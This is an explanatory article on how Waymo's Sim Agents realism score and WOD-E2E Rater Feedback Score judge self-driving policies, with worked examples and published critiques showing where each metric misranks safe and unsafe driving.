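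The score measures how likely the recorded eight seconds would be if real traffic behaved like the simulation. It covers speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. It also covers distances to other road users and the road edge, time to collision, collisions and leaving the road. The 2025 version added red-light violations. The score does not include jerk or distance from the lane centre.

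For each quantity, the software sorts the simulated readings for one road user into bins. If q(xᵢ) is the share of simulated readings in the same bin as the recorded reading xᵢ, then for N recorded readings

likelihood = exp[(ln q(x₁) + … + ln q(x_N))/N]

This is the geometric mean of the shares. The software adds 0.1 to the count in every bin so that an empty bin does not make the result zero.

Suppose a recorded driver has five acceleration readings, one from braking harder than 1 m/s² and four from driving at a nearly steady speed. Thirty-two simulations with five readings each give 160 readings.

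| Simulated driver | Braking | Steady | Speeding up | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the recording | 32 | 128 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Roughly human | 32 | 112 | 16 | 0.54 |
| Always gentle | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Lurching | 64 | 32 | 64 | 0.23 |

The driver that is always gentle scores no better than the one that lurches, because both differ from the recording. That makes sense for simulated traffic, which should contain as much hard braking as real traffic, but a passenger would much prefer the gentle driver.

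Even the exact copy scores only 0.61, because the software pools readings from the whole eight seconds and ignores when each one occurred. A car that brakes after the stop line can therefore get the same acceleration score as one that brakes before it. In the 2023 contest, exact copies of the recordings had a likelihood of 0.33 for acceleration and a total score of 0.722. The best entry scored 0.645.

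### Judging a driving policy by its realism

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also uses this score as one of its metrics for evaluating learned driving policies, and notes that the score's three groups of measures largely overlap with nuPlan's checks on comfort, collisions and staying on the road. Daphne Cornelisse writes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that one reason to want a policy to resemble human drivers is that a car that blends in is more likely to coordinate well with people on real roads.

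Cornelisse, one of PufferDrive's developers, nevertheless found several problems with using the score in this way. The four motion terms account for only 20% of the total, while collisions and leaving the road account for 25% each. (In Montali and colleagues' paper, the motion terms had 4/11, or 36%.) An exact copy averaged 0.49 on the motion terms in 2023, so a policy that moved nothing like a person would lose only about 0.1 from its total score.

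The score also records only whether a road user collides at least once in each simulation. Cornelisse started with copies of recorded drives, which scored 0.82 on a cleaned set of scenes, and added artificial collisions. One collision in each of the 32 simulations lowered the score to 0.57, but many collisions within a single simulation barely changed it.

Errors in the recordings cause another problem, because a policy has to crash to match a recording that contains a collision. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the data shows normal driving.

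Cornelisse then scored a "superhuman" policy that followed the recorded paths exactly, but with every collision and road departure deleted. Removing these apparent mistakes lowered the score to 0.72, which would have placed the policy 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is only a rough guide because the leaderboard uses different scenes, and Cornelisse shows that scores vary noticeably between sets of scenes.

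*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar conflict between trained policies. A policy that learned by driving among copies of itself scored 0.68, with especially low likelihoods for speed and acceleration. Training it to stay close to human data as well raised the score to 0.725. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often and completed fewer tasks. The score can detect unnatural motion, but a higher total does not mean better driving.

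Montali and colleagues list safety, comfort and progress as the aims of a driving policy, but realism as the aim of a simulation. Some real drivers are distracted, so a simulator that removes every close call would make the software under test look safer than it is. Cornelisse acknowledges that Waymo does not present the contest as a test of driving policies, and suggests treating safety as a separate requirement and taking timing into account. Those changes would stop the contest from rewarding crashes, but a policy would still lose points for braking more gently than people do.

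### How raters score three paths

Waymo's second benchmark, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), relies on people to judge which driving is good. It contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals on the road or a cyclist losing control. A policy receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a general direction, then plans the car's path for the next five seconds.

To produce the ratings, Waymo's labellers first find the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths, and software selects a varied set of them, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10. They can watch the scene on video and on a map, and see how each path would interact with the recorded movements of other road users.

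Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when several faults occur together.

The software scores a new path based on how close it is to a rated one. It compares their positions three and five seconds ahead, and the allowed difference depends on the rated path's initial speed.

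| Initial speed | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s (5 km/h) | 0.5 m sideways, 2 m lengthwise | 0.9 m sideways, 3.6 m lengthwise |
| 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more | 1 m sideways, 4 m lengthwise | 1.8 m sideways, 7.2 m lengthwise |

Between those speeds, the allowance grows steadily. A path within both allowances gets the full score s of the rated path. Outside them, it gets

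s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the sideways or lengthwise error divided by its allowance, whichever is larger. Suppose the best path has a score of 10, and at 50 km/h a new path is 1.2 m to one side of it after three seconds and 2 m after five. The two scores are 6.3 and 7.7, with an average of 7.0.

The software compares the new path with the three rated paths, keeps the highest score, and sets the final score to 4 if it would otherwise be lower. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* instead describes matching the new path to the closest rated one, which could give a lower score where two allowances overlap. The overall Rater Feedback Score is an average over 11 types of situation.

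Unlike a fixed rule about lane position, this scoring allows several good answers. If the raters approve of moving over for a cyclist, a policy that does so gets full marks. But the allowance is wide enough that, at 50 km/h, a car could be 90 cm to the side of the best path after three seconds without losing any points. If the best path is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, that would put the side of a 1.8 m wide car over the line.

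The formula also ignores how the car moves between the two positions. A planned path could follow the best one at 50 km/h but swing half a metre to each side every two seconds, and it would still get full marks because it always stays within the allowance. Its lateral acceleration would peak at 4.9 m/s², about nuPlan's very permissive limit, and its jerk at 15.5 m/s³.

Because the minimum score is 4, a serious mistake lowers a policy's average only a little. A policy that scores 8.7 in nine scenes and drives into something in the tenth can still average 8.2, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 8.1 in every scene.

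### Ratings and trajectory error

Waymo also reports trajectory error, measured from the highest-rated path. Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild tendency for policies with lower error to get better ratings. *DriveMA* (2026) lists four planners that rank in opposite order on the two measures.

| Planner | Rater Feedback Score | Trajectory error over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 2.81 m |
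| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 2.89 m |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 2.99 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |

The measures sometimes agree. One version of DriveMA had the lowest error in the comparison and a rating of 8.060, higher than all four. The two measures can differ because trajectory error counts every metre of distance from a single path, while the Rater Feedback Score allows several metres of deviation lengthwise and accepts more than one good path.

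In the supplement to a later version of the paper, *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo compared both measures with results from a simulator in which other traffic reacted. The ratings chose the same best path as the simulator's checks 82% of the time, compared with 51% for trajectory error. Choosing one of three paths at random would match about 33% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters' judgments are sensible. However, the simulated car followed the rated paths themselves, so the test provides little evidence about whether the distance formula scores new paths sensibly.

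### Scores above the recorded drive

A policy called Poutine won the 2025 contest with a score of 7.99. *Poutine* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward, raised its score from 7.91. A similar policy, AutoVLA, used trajectory error as its reward and scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues cite the gap between the two policies as evidence for training on the ratings. But that training improved Poutine by only 0.08 points, so most of the 0.43-point gap probably came from other differences, such as the training data.

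Waymo has no formal contest in 2026 but keeps the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. A larger version of DriveMA scored 8.079 in May. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the highest published score. Seo and Joa used an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning a path. They added a way to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the plan, because the reasoning is sometimes wrong.

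*Poutine* reports that the paths Waymo's cars took score 8.13 on the validation scenes. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on about three quarters of those scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 without their addition scored 8.24 on the same subset. Waymo's software was driving in some of the recordings, so they are not a purely human standard. The leading policies now score about as well as the recorded drives, which means either that they plan that well or that the score no longer reflects their remaining faults.

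Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found evidence for the second explanation. They selected 151 validation scenes and asked people whether a policy's plan added any danger compared with the recorded drive. After further checks by AI agents and human reviewers, 65% of the plans from their own version of Poutine and 51% of those from another planner, RAP, added a threat. Even among the tenth of plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat.

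Three of their example plans scored a perfect 10. In the first, the recorded car gave way to a cyclist but the planned path did not. In the second, the recorded car waited while the planned path crept into a junction. In both cases, the raters had given 10 points to a path that made the same mistake as the plan, so the ratings were at fault. In the third, the planned path headed towards the edge of the road on a sharp turn. The path the raters scored highest was sound, so the distance formula was at fault.

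These threat rates are high partly because Sun and colleagues told annotators to count any plausible added risk, including possible future risk. The recorded drive is also the reference, so a policy gets no credit for avoiding a danger that the recorded car did not avoid. The rates do not mean that 65% of Poutine's plans would cause a crash.

The Rater Feedback Score also correctly ranked RAP above Poutine, which added threats more often, even though Poutine had the lower trajectory error (2.44 m against 2.62 m). For individual plans, however, Sun and colleagues found that trajectory error indicated added threats better than the ratings did.

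### Bad habits, missing motion and the scoring rules

A common objection to human standards is that people drive badly. This applies strongly to the Sim Agents score, because a policy has to reproduce bad habits to match the recordings. The Rater Feedback Score avoids part of the problem, because raters can give a low score to what a driver did and a high score to a path nobody drove. But raters can also share drivers' habits, as the 10 points for not yielding to a cyclist suggest.

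Raters also cannot feel the car move. Their instructions cover unnecessary or sudden braking but not jerk, hard cornering or weaving. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second when a car has to avoid a falling scooter. That is reasonable for the emergencies in their dataset, but it does not justify using the score for ordinary journeys, where a policy may brake at hundreds of junctions without an emergency.

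Even judging danger from images takes practice. In Sun and colleagues' study, three researchers agreed fairly well, with an overlap of 79%. One of them knew the labelling scheme in detail, and the other two were inconsistent at first but improved after seeing more examples. Two other annotators were less consistent because they had difficulty working out the car's motion from a path drawn on camera images. Waymo's raters are trained and can step through the scene, which should reduce this problem, but Xu and colleagues do not report how often two raters give the same path the same score.

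Song and colleagues objected that nobody outside Waymo could know what separates a 7 from an 8, because the scoring rules were not public. Xu and colleagues' list of deductions resolves much of this objection. An 8 can result from one safety fault, or from one case of unnecessary braking and one of inefficiency. A 7 has an additional minor fault.

The published rules treat those two kinds of 8 as equally good. Read literally, they would even give 8 points to a path whose only fault was a collision. Raters probably mark such paths lower in practice, but the rules allow extra deductions only for combinations of faults. Anyone who considers one near miss worse than two minor delays would need the separate deductions as well as the total.

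### Whose driving style?

Both Waymo benchmarks apply the same standard to every passenger, though people drive in different styles. Another benchmark, StyleDrive, is meant to account for these differences. Song and colleagues explain that it uses a trained vision-language model to find scenes with different driving styles, then adjusts important parts of EPDMS to match those styles. A cautious car could then make less progress without losing points.

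Adjusting the criteria removes the need for one ideal driver, but someone still has to choose the style. A car that brakes late and hard might match an "aggressive" label and still upset its passengers. To measure comfort with such a score, a developer would have to know which style each passenger wants.

The Leeds simulator experiment offers little support for the guess that people want the car to drive as they do. Participants preferred both human recordings to the learned controller, but they also preferred the defensive recording to the aggressive one. With only one recording of each style, the experiment can't show how much caution people want or whether aggressive drivers would choose differently.

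The Delft pushes and the German braking tests showed that passengers' preferences vary. That is a reason to offer a choice of driving styles, but not to copy each person's own driving. Drivers rarely get carsick, so a person may be comfortable driving in a style that would make them ill in the back seat.
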